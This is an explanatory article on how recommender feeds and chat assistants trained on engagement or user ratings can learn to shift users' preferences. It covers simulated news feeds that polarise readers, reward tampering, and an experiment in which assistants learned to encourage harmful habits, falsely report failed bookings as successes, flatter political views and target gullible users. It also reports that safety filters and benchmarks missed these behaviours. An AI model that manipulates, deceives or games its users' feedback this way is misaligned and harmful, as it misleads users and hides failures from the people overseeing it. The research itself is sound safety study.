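# What recommender systems teach about penalising preference change in conversational AI assistants

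## Background: feeds, assistants and preferences that move

A recommender system selects items for a particular person, such as videos, posts or products, from a collection too large to browse. A conversational AI assistant replies to what its user writes, using a large language model, which is a neural network that produces text. Companies tune both kinds of system on evidence of what people like, and both can change those preferences. A preference shift is a change over time in what a person would choose or value, whatever its cause. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers worked out how a system rewarded for satisfying users could increase its reward by shifting their preferences. They also proposed remedies, including a training penalty on shifts that differ from how a person's preferences would have changed without the system. Most of this work concerned recommender feeds, which differ from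 conversations in several practical ways.

### How a feed selects what to show

At each step, a recommender shows the user a list of items, called a slate, and the user picks one or leaves. The system's policy is the rule that chooses the next slate based on earlier slates and the user's responses to them. Designers usually tune the policy to increase engagement, meaning clicks, saves, viewing time and similar signs of attention.

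Usually, a model estimates how likely the user is to respond to each candidate item, and the items with the highest scores go on the slate. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the code that the social network X announced in January 2026 ranks posts this way, by predicted probability of engagement, whether or not they come from accounts the user follows. A policy that considers only the next response is myopic. Its horizon, the number of future steps whose reward it is trained to maximise, is one. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), by researchers at Google, YouTube and the University of Texas, described most practical recommenders as estimating immediate engagement, and tested an alternative with a longer horizon live on YouTube.

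That alternative was reinforcement learning, a method in which a program takes actions, receives a number called the reward after each, and adjusts its policy to maximise the total. Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RecoMind*, give a worked case from engineers at Pinterest. The information available to their policy consists of a numerical summary of the user's interests and the most recent items shown, with the user's response to each. The action is one item out of as many as 100 million. The reward is a weighted sum of the probabilities of various responses, such as saving an item or hiding it. Training maximises the expected value of

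r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

over a session, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The score attached to an item therefore changes its meaning. Under the old model it estimated the response to that item, and under the new one it estimates all the reward that will follow in the session if the item appears now. The engineers trained the policy against a simulated user, which they built from the existing prediction model, and then tried it on a video platform. The number of videos that people watched for more than ten seconds rose by 15.81%.

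Full reinforcement learning is still hard to run on a large platform. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), also from Pinterest, attribute this to the amount of data it needs, the enormous number of possible actions and reward designs that do not transfer from one part of a product to another. They instead took users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for behaviour that preceded a move to three or more active days in each of the next two. Saving items and exploring related ones in depth predicted the move. Light browsing across many topics predicted the opposite, after correcting for how much each user had seen. Pinterest now rewards its ranking models for the deeper behaviour on its home feed, in search and in notifications. Wang and colleagues acknowledge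 that the evidence that deeper sessions bring people back sooner is correlational. Still, this design lets engineers aim a feed at what users will do weeks later, even though it scores items one at a time.

### How an assistant learns from ratings

A chat assistant has no collection of items to rank, so its designers need another way to tell good replies from bad ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes replies to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals and updates the model to make higher-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and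 their relative weights shape the resulting model.

Many of these ratings begin with paid annotators. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe the procedure behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which are products for entertainment and company more than for information. Annotators see a conversation and two possible next replies, and choose the more engaging. A second neural network, the reward model, then learns to give each reply a score r that accounts for those choices. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B is

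1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

When two replies have equal scores, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers either one is 50%, and a lead of one point raises it to about 73% for the higher-scoring reply. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of new replies without an annotator.

Users supply ratings too. Nie and colleagues trained separate models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write explicit feedback. They found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only two of the predictions, continuing and thumbs-up, to pick out good replies as training examples, and they call the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses the heart reaction as its signal. Heart reactions are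 sparse, but a large service collects enough of them to train on, and they are easy to interpret and correlated with longer-term satisfaction. The paper also suggests a user's return the next day as a possible signal. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. The Wall Street Journal, in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that the model had also learned from users' choices between paired responses, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day.

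In nearly all of this, each rating applies to a single reply. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) therefore give the standard training of language models as an example of a myopic objective, though they add that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic. A prediction that the user will write again already looks one turn ahead. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a notice about the April update, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Feeds had moved in the same direction some years earlier.

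### Preferences as a hidden state

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) model a user's preferences as changing over time, whereas click prediction treats them as something to discover. The preferences at time t are a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item is a list of the same length, x. The value of the item to the user is the dot product uₜ·x, which is large when the item is strong in the features the user favours. Preferences are part of a wider internal state, which includes everything else that governs the user's behaviour, such as expectations about what the feed will show next. Each slate of items the recommender shows influences the next internal state. The recommender records only the slates and the user's choices, so anyone who wants to know whether the internal state has changed must infer it from behaviour.

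An example shows why it matters that preferences change. Suppose that a person gets a value of 0.5 from a cooking video and 0.4 from a political one, and that watching one political video raises the value of the next to 0.7. A policy with a horizon of one shows the cooking video. Over two steps, cooking yields 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 and politics yields 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, so a policy with a horizon of two shows political videos. By the person's initial preferences, the two political videos are worth only 0.8. Training maximises total value, with no term for the change in preferences. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a system that completely overwrote its users' preferences would count as performing well as long as they stayed engaged.

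The central worry is that a system rewarded for satisfying preferences can get more reward by making them easier to satisfy. Some preferences are easier to satisfy because more content exists to serve them, and others because a strong taste produces more engagement than a mild one. The system can learn to do this without any concept of a preference, as long as certain slates tend to precede periods of high reward and training picks up the pattern.

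The same reasoning applies to an assistant. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues replace preferences with a broader "cognitive state", which includes beliefs and emotions as well as tastes. They imagine a woman called Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might do better by soothing her worries about health than by holding her to the plan. Alice would end up content with a result that would have horrified her at the start. Whether the assistant should serve Alice as she was at the start or as she later became is a question about values that data on her satisfaction cannot settle.

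In the 2022 model, "preferences" are whatever explains a choice at a given moment. This is less than most people mean by their values, and the paper lists it among the model's limitations. Preference change is also not always harmful. People turn to tutors and therapists partly to change, and they may want the same from an educational or therapeutic chatbot.

### How a diagram shows an incentive

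A causal influence diagram can represent the worry without numbers. It consists of points joined by arrows that run from cause to effect and never form a loop. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, distinguish the system's decision, the utility its training maximises, and other relevant variables. One of their examples has three points: the posts a recommender shows, the user's opinion, and the user's clicks. Posts influence opinion, and opinion influences clicks. Another arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, because some posts attract more clicks than others even among readers with the same opinion.

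The system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion if it can gain reward by influencing that opinion. For instance, it might gain reward by showing posts that stir strong emotions, if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. To isolate this route, Everitt and colleagues use a thought experiment in which the user sees the same post but holds the opinion that a different post would have produced. If the expected number of clicks changes, then influencing opinion affects reward separately from the post's appeal. The formal definition requires this to hold for every optimal policy. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the utility, as in posts → opinion → clicks.

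Without the arrow from opinion to clicks, the posts could still change what the user thinks, but the change would be a side effect rather than a way for the system to get more clicks. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) discusses this distinction as part of a search for a safer training objective.

The horizon becomes relevant when the diagram covers several steps. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows a recommender whose choice of posts at one step influences the user's state at later steps, and each of those states affects a later reward. Training the recommender to maximise the sum of the rewards creates an incentive to influence those later states.

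An incentive of this kind is a property of the training set-up, and a given system may not act on it. Training may stop too early, or supply too little data, for the system to find the strategy that earns more reward. Researchers call it user tampering when a recommender does find that strategy and raises its later reward by changing its user. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and whoever draws it must already know which arrows exist. Carroll and colleagues add that there is no clean boundary between a person's preferences and beliefs, which a diagram may draw as separate points.

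For an assistant, the three points are the reply, the user's opinion and the thumbs-up, and the arrows between them are the same. If the rating comes from a paid annotator who took no part in the conversation, the reply affects the rating through the annotator's opinion instead of the user's.

### The two settings compared

| | Feed | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Action | A slate of existing items | A reply in newly written text |
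| What the user does in response | Picks, saves or hides an item, or leaves | Writes another message, reacts, asks for a different reply, or leaves |
| What earns reward | Engagement, observed or predicted | A reward model's score, sometimes combined with users' reactions |
| What is hidden | Preferences and the rest of the user's internal state | The same, though users may describe parts of it in words |
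| Number of steps | One response, a session, or proxies for return over weeks | Usually one reply, within a conversation of any length |
| What "no system" would mean | A recommender that shows random slates, as an approximation | A policy of doing nothing, which a designer must still define |

The last row matters because judging whether a system has changed someone requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. For this comparison, Carroll and colleagues use random slates in their 2022 paper on feeds, and a policy that takes no action in their 2024 paper, which also covers assistants. The first row matters because a feed's designer can list every item the system might show and draw some at random, whereas nobody can list every reply an assistant could give. A click also selects one item over others on the same slate, while an assistant's user ordinarily sees one reply and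 answers it in words. Methods for detecting, penalising or preventing preference shifts rely on these features of a feed to different degrees, so the question is which methods need a feature that a conversation lacks.

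## How a recommender learns to change its users

The arrows from posts to opinion to clicks show that a recommender could gain reward by changing its user, but not whether a learning algorithm would find that strategy. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) drew a more detailed diagram of a news feed that uses reinforcement learning, then trained a small recommender on simulated readers to see what it would do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already suggested that such systems might make people easier to predict, but Evans and Kasirzadeh, who coined the term "user tampering", knew of no earlier formal account or demonstration.

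### Why the record of clicks is not enough

At each step t, the recommender is in a state Sₜ and takes an action Aₜ, which leads to a new state Sₜ₊₁ and a reward Rₜ. In a news feed, the state must record how recent recommendations performed, such as the number of clicks on each category of article over the last hour, six hours and day. It may also include the activity of the user's friends or the time of day. The action is to recommend an article. The reward comes from comparing Sₜ with Sₜ₊₁, since the change in the record shows whether the user clicked.

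In a causal influence diagram of this description, the state and the action together cause the next state, and the two states determine the reward. A recommendation can affect the reward only by changing the record of clicks. This isn't worrying, because a recommender is supposed to improve that record by finding articles that people like.

Evans and Kasirzadeh show with an example that this diagram is incomplete. Two students, Alice and Bob, have just joined a platform, and both have clicked on the same three recommended articles about student politics. The recommender therefore records the same state for both. But Alice clicked because she cares about politics, while Bob, who has no interest in politics, clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. If the platform now recommends an article on federal politics, Alice is more likely than Bob to click. The simple diagram cannot explain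 this difference, because it contains the same state and the same action for both students.

The missing variable is the user's preferences, opinions and interests, written here as θₜ. Evans and Kasirzadeh do not specify its form, and they allow it to depend on the user's whole history. It needs an arrow to the next state, θₜ → Sₜ₊₁, because interests affect clicks. It also needs an incoming arrow from the previous recommendation, Aₜ → θₜ₊₁, because what people read affects what interests them later. Together, the two arrows create a new route to reward:

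Aₜ → θₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₂ → Rₜ₊₁

Today's article changes the user's interests, which affect whether the user clicks on tomorrow's article, and that click produces tomorrow's reward. The change in interests does not affect the reward for today's article, Rₜ, so a myopic recommender, which maximises only Rₜ, has no incentive to cause it.

Designers cannot easily remove either arrow. Users' interests will respond to what they read whatever the designers do. The arrow from interests to the next state would disappear if the state contained no trace of users' reactions, but then the recommender could not learn how one recommendation affects the success of the next. Reinforcement learning is used in order to learn this.

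### Learnable and exploited tampering

With the new route, the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on the user's interests, but it does not establish that changing those interests would increase the recommender's expected reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another, so a diagram can rule out an incentive for influence but can never prove that one exists. Evans and Kasirzadeh therefore use a stronger notion, the instrumental goal. A recommender has an instrumental goal to move a variable in some direction if it can do so and doing so would raise its expected reward.

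They therefore define user tampering as learnable for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect θₜ for at least one step t.

Their other definition concerns what a recommender actually does. A recommender exploits user tampering if and only if there is some state sₜ for which

π(sₜ) = aₜ and π′(sₜ) ≠ aₜ.

Here π is the policy that the recommender learned, and π′ is the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on interests. The paper writes this condition as Aₜ ⊥ θₜ₊₁, the usual notation for statistical independence, but explains it in causal terms. The causal reading works better because a feed that responds to clicks shows articles that correlate with its user's interests even if it never changes them.

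In the earlier example of cooking and political videos, tampering is learnable for a recommender with a horizon of two, because creating a taste for politics raises the total from 1.0 to 1.1. If the trained recommender opens with politics, it exploits tampering, since it would have opened with cooking if the first video had no effect on the user's tastes. If training ended before the recommender learned to open with politics, it would keep showing cooking videos, and tampering would be learnable but not exploited. Evans and Kasirzadeh therefore call learnability necessary but not sufficient for tampering to appear in a policy.

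The definition of exploitation is broader than its name suggests, because it includes cases where the recommender gains nothing by changing the user. Suppose that a few gardening videos happen to replace a user's taste for cooking with an equally strong taste for gardening, and that the recommender notices and follows the change. In a world where videos had no such effect, the same record of clicks would have pointed to different interests, so the trained policy might have chosen differently. That difference would meet the definition. Comparing actions across the two worlds shows that influence on the user affected the policy, but not why. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a way to describe what is missing by separating incentives, which concern whether the best policies would benefit from controlling a variable, from intention, which concerns a system's reasons for choosing its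 policy.

### The simulated news feed

In the simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user. Each time, it picks one of three news sources: one consistently left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing. The user's interests consist of three numbers, the probabilities of clicking on an article from each source. A click earns a reward of 1. The discount factor γ is 0.999, so a click at the end of the episode counts for nearly as much as a click at the start. Evans and Kasirzadeh created five users:

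| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

A polarisation rule can change these starting values. Whenever a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies that user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, averaging 1.055. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way. Evans and Kasirzadeh capped every probability at an arbitrary 0.75 because it seemed unrealistic for anyone to click on everything.

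A rough calculation with the average factor shows when tampering increases total clicks. For the strong-left user, sending one right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 expected clicks. It adds 0.4 × 0.055 = 0.022 to the probability of a click on each later left-wing article, so the recommender needs 14 more left-wing articles to make up the loss. In a short episode, tampering would therefore reduce total clicks. Over 30 steps, left-wing articles alone would bring 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Eleven right-wing articles followed by 19 left-wing ones would bring about 14.8, because the first eleven raise the probability of a click on a left-wing article from 0.40 to about 0.72.

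The recommender has no access to this calculation, the polarisation rule or the identity of the user it is serving. Its state consists of six counts: how many articles it has recommended from each source, and how many of those the user has clicked on. These counts have just under two million possible combinations.

Evans and Kasirzadeh trained it by Q-learning. In the tabular form they used, the algorithm keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each pair of state and action. The entry estimates the total reward to come if the recommender takes action a in state s and makes the best choices it knows of afterwards. After each recommendation, the algorithm moves the entry part of the way towards

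r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. Over many episodes, the value of late clicks spreads back through the table to the early recommendations that made them more likely. A right-wing article that a left-wing user ignores can therefore end up with a high value.

Large platforms would use a neural network instead of a table because they have too many states to list. Evans and Kasirzadeh preferred the table because tabular Q-learning provably converges towards the best policy, so the result would not depend on the quirks of a network. But the proof assumes that the state contains everything that affects what happens next. That assumption fails in the Alice and Bob example, and it also fails for the simulated users, whose interests cannot be fully inferred from the six counts.

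In each training episode, the recommender served one of the five users, chosen at random. After training, Evans and Kasirzadeh ran the policy for 10,000 episodes with each user. For each step, they recorded how often the policy chose each source and how much reward it had earned so far.

With left-wing and right-wing users, the policy first used its early recommendations, and the clicks they drew, to infer which side the user was on. It then polarised the user by recommending articles from the opposing source, even though these drew fewer immediate clicks. Later in the episode it switched to articles from the user's own side, which the polarised user was more likely to click. The reward function didn't mention political leanings, and nobody had instructed the recommender to polarise anyone.

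The polarising phase is the best evidence that the recommender exploited tampering. An opposing article at the start might be sent to learn about the user. Once the record clearly points to one side, another opposing article is less likely to get a click and would provide little new information. If articles had no effect on interests, the recommender would have almost no reason to send it.

The centrist user was the exception because the polarisation rule applies only to people who lean left or right, so no recommendation could make this user click more. The strategy carried over to simulated users who were not in the training set, so the policy probably had not just memorised five sets of probabilities. But the new users followed the same polarisation rule, so the test does not show how the policy would perform with people who react differently.

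Evans and Kasirzadeh also tested two other recommenders for comparison. One picked sources at random. The other, a baseline for a good policy, followed a simple rule modelled on a multi-armed bandit, a method that tries out the options and then favours those that have given the best results. This rule may polarise users by accident while trying out the sources, but not as part of a plan.

### What the polarisation rule assumes

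The simulated users can change in only one way. Being shown opposing articles makes them more likely to click on their own side's articles, even if they do not read the opposing ones. The effect never fades, and no article makes a user more moderate or less interested in politics. Under this rule, a recommender with enough steps left can always gain by polarising a partisan user who is below the cap. The simulation therefore tests whether the algorithm finds a rewarding strategy that Evans and Kasirzadeh made available, and is not evidence that such a strategy exists on real platforms. They describe the rule as highly simplified and say they did not intend to model polarisation in detail.

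The rule comes from research on social media in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, but other experiments have found different effects. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* reports one such increase on Twitter, but also a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from the other side reduced people's hostility towards their political opponents. Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022), in *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, gave American liberals incentives to read outlets such as Breitbart, and conservatives incentives to read outlets such as Mother Jones. They found little evidence that this backfired. In Türkiye, Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025), in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, exposed people to news from the other side for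 seven months and found some ideological moderation, the opposite of the simulated effect. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment that increased how much 23,377 users saw from the other side and had no measurable effect on their attitudes.

These findings make the particular strategy in the simulation less plausible for a real feed, but they do not rule it out, because the rule concerns clicks, and people might click more on their own side's articles without changing their opinions. The general argument also does not depend on politics. Evans and Kasirzadeh imagine a drinks company whose advertisements show people playing basketball. A recommender might learn to show basketball posts first, creating an interest in the sport, and then show the advertisement. Or posts about a certain singer might attract unusually high engagement because the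 singer's fans like to talk in the comments, so a recommender could gain by turning more people into fans. Many people would find these changes harmless, or even welcome. The formal definitions treat them the same way as political polarisation, because they concern how a recommender gains reward, not whether the user is worse off.

Evans and Kasirzadeh conclude from the diagram that any recommender can learn to tamper with its users if its reward depends on how they visibly respond and it takes into account how its choices affect later rewards. Removing either feature would prevent this. But they consider it implausible that commercial platforms would stop rewarding engagement, and a recommender that ignored later rewards would have no need for reinforcement learning. They therefore think a news recommender built entirely on reinforcement learning almost certainly cannot be both safe and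 commercially viable.

This goes slightly further than the diagram supports. The two features guarantee a path from recommendations through interests to reward, but the recommender can gain from using that path only if some of the interests it can lead users to are more rewarding than others, which the diagram doesn't show. That assumption is plausible for a large platform, where the supply of content and the strength of people's reactions vary widely between topics, but it is a claim about users and content that needs checking.

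A recommender could also be designed to tamper with its users' preferences. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, built on this work by training simulated recommenders with incentives to polarise or depolarise their users. Sparr aimed to show that the technique might be feasible in future, and did not claim that anyone was using it. Evans and Kasirzadeh's result is more troubling in one respect, because their recommender learned to polarise users when it was rewarded only for clicks.

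### Why most fixes for reward tampering do not transfer

Everitt and colleagues had already studied a similar problem, reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward. In reward-function tampering, the system changes the rule that converts events into reward. One of their examples is a program that moves around a grid and should earn reward for pushing diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. At first the reward rule wrongly favours rocks over diamonds, and some squares on the grid change the rule's settings. The best strategy for an ordinary reinforcement learning program is to use those squares to make both diamonds and rocks count, then push both into the goal area.

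Everitt and colleagues also mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. They write that this would be reward tampering if the hypothesis is true and the algorithms are supposed to serve useful content. The suggestion has some appeal, since the user's reaction determines whether a recommendation is rewarded.

Evans and Kasirzadeh disagree and call user tampering a form of transition tampering. The user is part of the environment, so polarising a user changes the transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Here that includes the probability that the user clicks a given article. The feed's reward function is a fixed piece of code that might, for example, give one point per click, and polarising the user does not alter it.

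The difference affects what a remedy can aim for. In the grid, the program's reward is R(Sₜ; θₜ), where θₜ is the current settings of the rule. The correct settings, θ*, exist beyond the program's reach, so a good design can try to recover them. A feed has no such fixed reference, because its recommendations alter the user's real interests and no unaltered copy exists. The distinction becomes less clear when a company retrains an assistant's reward model on ratings from the assistant's own users, because users whose opinions have changed may then change the reward function too.

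Three of the designs that Everitt and colleagues propose depend on a condition called uninformativity, which requires that the hidden quantity that defines the correct reward has no direct effect on the next state. The first design evaluates future events by the program's current reward rule, but takes into account that its later actions may follow a different rule. The second treats the correct rule as unknown and learns about it from the user's behaviour. The third estimates what rule the user would have provided if the program had followed a fixed, safe policy, and optimises for that rule.

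For a feed, Evans and Kasirzadeh interpret this as a ban on the arrow θₜ → Sₜ₊₁, which means the user's interests could not affect the record of clicks. But the Alice and Bob example showed that this arrow is necessary. Without it, the recommender would lose the feedback it learns from.

The argument shows that the proofs behind the three designs do not apply to feeds, though the designs may still work in practice. Everitt and colleagues expect that their assumptions will often hold only in part, and they recommend judging each case separately. The idea of asking what a user would have wanted under a safe policy remained useful, and Carroll and colleagues use a version of it to measure preference shifts in their own simulated recommender.

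One design does not need uninformativity. The program plans as if its current reward rule would govern all its future actions, so it has no incentive to change the rule. Evans and Kasirzadeh rejected this design along with the rest in the 2021 version of their paper, but in the 2023 published version they accept that it could in principle transfer to recommenders. For a feed, designers would build a model of the user's preferences at the start and reward the recommender for the clicks the model predicts, instead of the clicks the user makes. Everitt and colleagues had proposed the same change in *Agent Incentives*. The recommender would still benefit from choosing articles that suit the user, because these have the most predicted clicks. It would gain nothing by changing the user's interests, because the predictions would stay the same.

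This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on. If its training data include people's reactions to long sequences of posts, its predictions may include the effect of earlier posts on their opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest avoiding this by training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it on its own.

Evans and Kasirzadeh agree that predicted clicks would remove the incentive, but they doubt that anyone yet knows how to build a good enough model. They also point out that people change for reasons unrelated to the feed. If someone became interested in politics independently and clicked eagerly on the few political articles that appeared, a recommender relying on an old model would serve them poorly by continuing to show very few. Updating the model with the user's recent clicks would help, but those clicks also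 reflect the recommender's influence on the user's interests, so the update could restore the incentive the model was meant to remove. To update it safely, a designer would have to separate the changes the recommender caused from those that would have happened anyway.

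## The same incentive in language models trained on user feedback

The definitions of learnable and exploited user tampering also apply to a chat assistant, with replies in place of recommended articles. Whether an assistant meets them depends largely on who or what scores its replies.

### Who gives the score

If the reward is the user's own thumbs-up, an assistant can increase it by changing the user's opinions, as a recommender system can with a feed. But people mostly decide whether to click on an article before they read it, whereas they rate a reply after reading it. A reply can therefore change the opinion by which they judge it, so even an assistant trained on one reply at a time can gain from changing opinions.

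Evans and Kasirzadeh class user tampering in feeds as transition tampering because it changes the user, not the code that counts clicks. A designer can describe an assistant the same way, treating the code that gives one point for each thumbs-up as the reward function. But a thumbs-up judges the reply, so the designer could equally treat the user's standards as the reward function and the thumbs-up as its output. A reply that changes those standards would then change the reward function. The assistant's behaviour fits both descriptions equally well. Under either one, as with a feed, the designer has no record of the user's original standards to go back to.

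For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, engineers at Meta trained a reward model on a million replies from the Meta AI chatbot, a tenth of them with a heart reaction, to predict the probability that a reply would get a heart. They then froze the reward model and trained an assistant to write replies with high predicted probabilities. No user reads the replies written during this training, so a reply cannot raise its score by changing a reader. The assistant may still learn to persuade, because the reward model will favour persuasive replies if they drew more hearts in the past. But training cannot reward a new way of influencing people unless it resembles something that earned hearts before. Other new ways can be rewarded once the company collects ratings from people who have used the new assistant and fits the reward model again.

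Outside annotators are harder to exploit than users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that an assistant usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average. When the user does the rating, the conversation reveals a good deal about the rater. Some annotators also chat with the model they are judging, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did for an early dataset, which puts them in a position closer to a user's.

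### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what an assistant learns when it is trained on its users' ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users. They trained it with an iterated version of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies labelled good or bad. KTO therefore suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which seldom include two replies to the same message.

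In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, who rated its replies from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues averaged the ratings in each conversation, then treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They updated the model on both groups before the next round, and continued until the ratings stopped rising.

The users appeared in four environments, divided into 28 sub-environments such as gambling, flight booking and questions from socialists. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations so that the assistant would not get the same one twice.

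| Environment | Sub-environments | Turns | The user's situation | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | 1 | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | 4 | 2 | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Report a success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | 8 | 2 | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the dangers and encourage it |
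| Political questions | 4 | 1 | Asks a question that reveals a political leaning | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before training, the assistant behaved well almost entirely, apart from some bad advice in the action environment and a fair amount of political flattery. Harmful behaviour developed within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, wanted reassurance about selling medicine taken from work. The trained assistant called the plan clever and advised replacing the stock exactly, so that nobody would notice. Google's Gemma-2 models, in sizes up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same problems after training with little change to the method.

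In these first runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy talk, since many real people would prefer a hard truth. They therefore created a group of users who were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and rated encouragement highly, and a group of independent users who did not. The assistant had notes on each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were in the gullible group, it learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

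The assistant could learn to tell users apart without the word "gullible" in the notes. In a follow-up, the notes differed only in whether the person liked red or blue, and the assistant learned to encourage the people who liked red. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the assistant had to tell them apart as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users.

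As with the polarisation rule in the simulated news feed, the researchers built the opportunity into the users and tested whether the model would learn to exploit it. The experiment does not show how many real people would give a thumbs-up to encouragement they later regret. Williams and colleagues answer that the number hardly matters if 2% of users is enough. They also concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as the booking tool always failing and users always enjoying the harmful action when they take it.

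### Gaming a rating and changing a preference

Williams and colleagues call the behaviour they found "feedback gaming". They avoid "tampering" because they think that word better suits deeper and more lasting effects on users, such as changes in preferences or values. Their four environments differ in how close they come to such effects.

In therapy talk and political questions, the user expresses a wish or an opinion, the assistant endorses it, and the conversation ends with the rating. The assistant gets a high rating if the user already favours agreement, so it does not need to change the user. Training would probably have produced much the same flattery even if replies could not affect anyone's preferences, so these environments show gaming and give little reason to suspect user tampering.

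False reports of a successful booking are also gaming. The user wants the ticket as much as before and gives a good rating because they don't know the booking failed. Replies that cast doubt on the trip, such as one that questioned whether New York was a good idea in that weather, are different because they may get good ratings by making the user want the trip less. The experiment recorded the number of these replies and the ratings, but a high rating does not show whether the user still wanted to go.

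Action advice comes closest to user tampering. The user starts out undecided. After the assistant's reply, another language model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the simulation uses the estimate to draw the user's decision at random. A user who goes ahead has a good time and tends to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The route to reward is

reply → user's decision → later rating,

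which has the same shape as the route from an article through a reader's interests to a later click. If replies had no effect on the decision, encouragement would gain nothing by this route. What changes, however, is one decision about one act. No simulated user in the study carries a changed preference from one conversation into the next, so the study could not have reproduced the gradual shift that the news recommender brought about over 30 steps.

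### Safety data, filters and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues then looked for ways to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm. They mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. The examples came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgments about helpful and harmless replies, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a similar dataset. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data.

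They also used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict threshold. In another version, they used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In booking assistance, the assistant stopped reporting false successes but learned to steer users away from booking. The filter often missed this, even though its input included the tool's error message and its instructions explicitly classed hiding errors from the user as deception.

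In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the assistant learned to behave harmfully from the borderline cases that remained. So even a filter that classifies each conversation correctly can let through a pattern that training amplifies.

Standard tests mostly failed to reveal the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues used a test of toxic language and two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer, and the other checks whether it praises a piece of work more when the user likes it or wrote it. Scores often barely changed after training, and when 2% of the training users were susceptible, the assistant's scores did not differ from the original model's. Adding safety data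 improved some scores, but the harmful behaviour remained.

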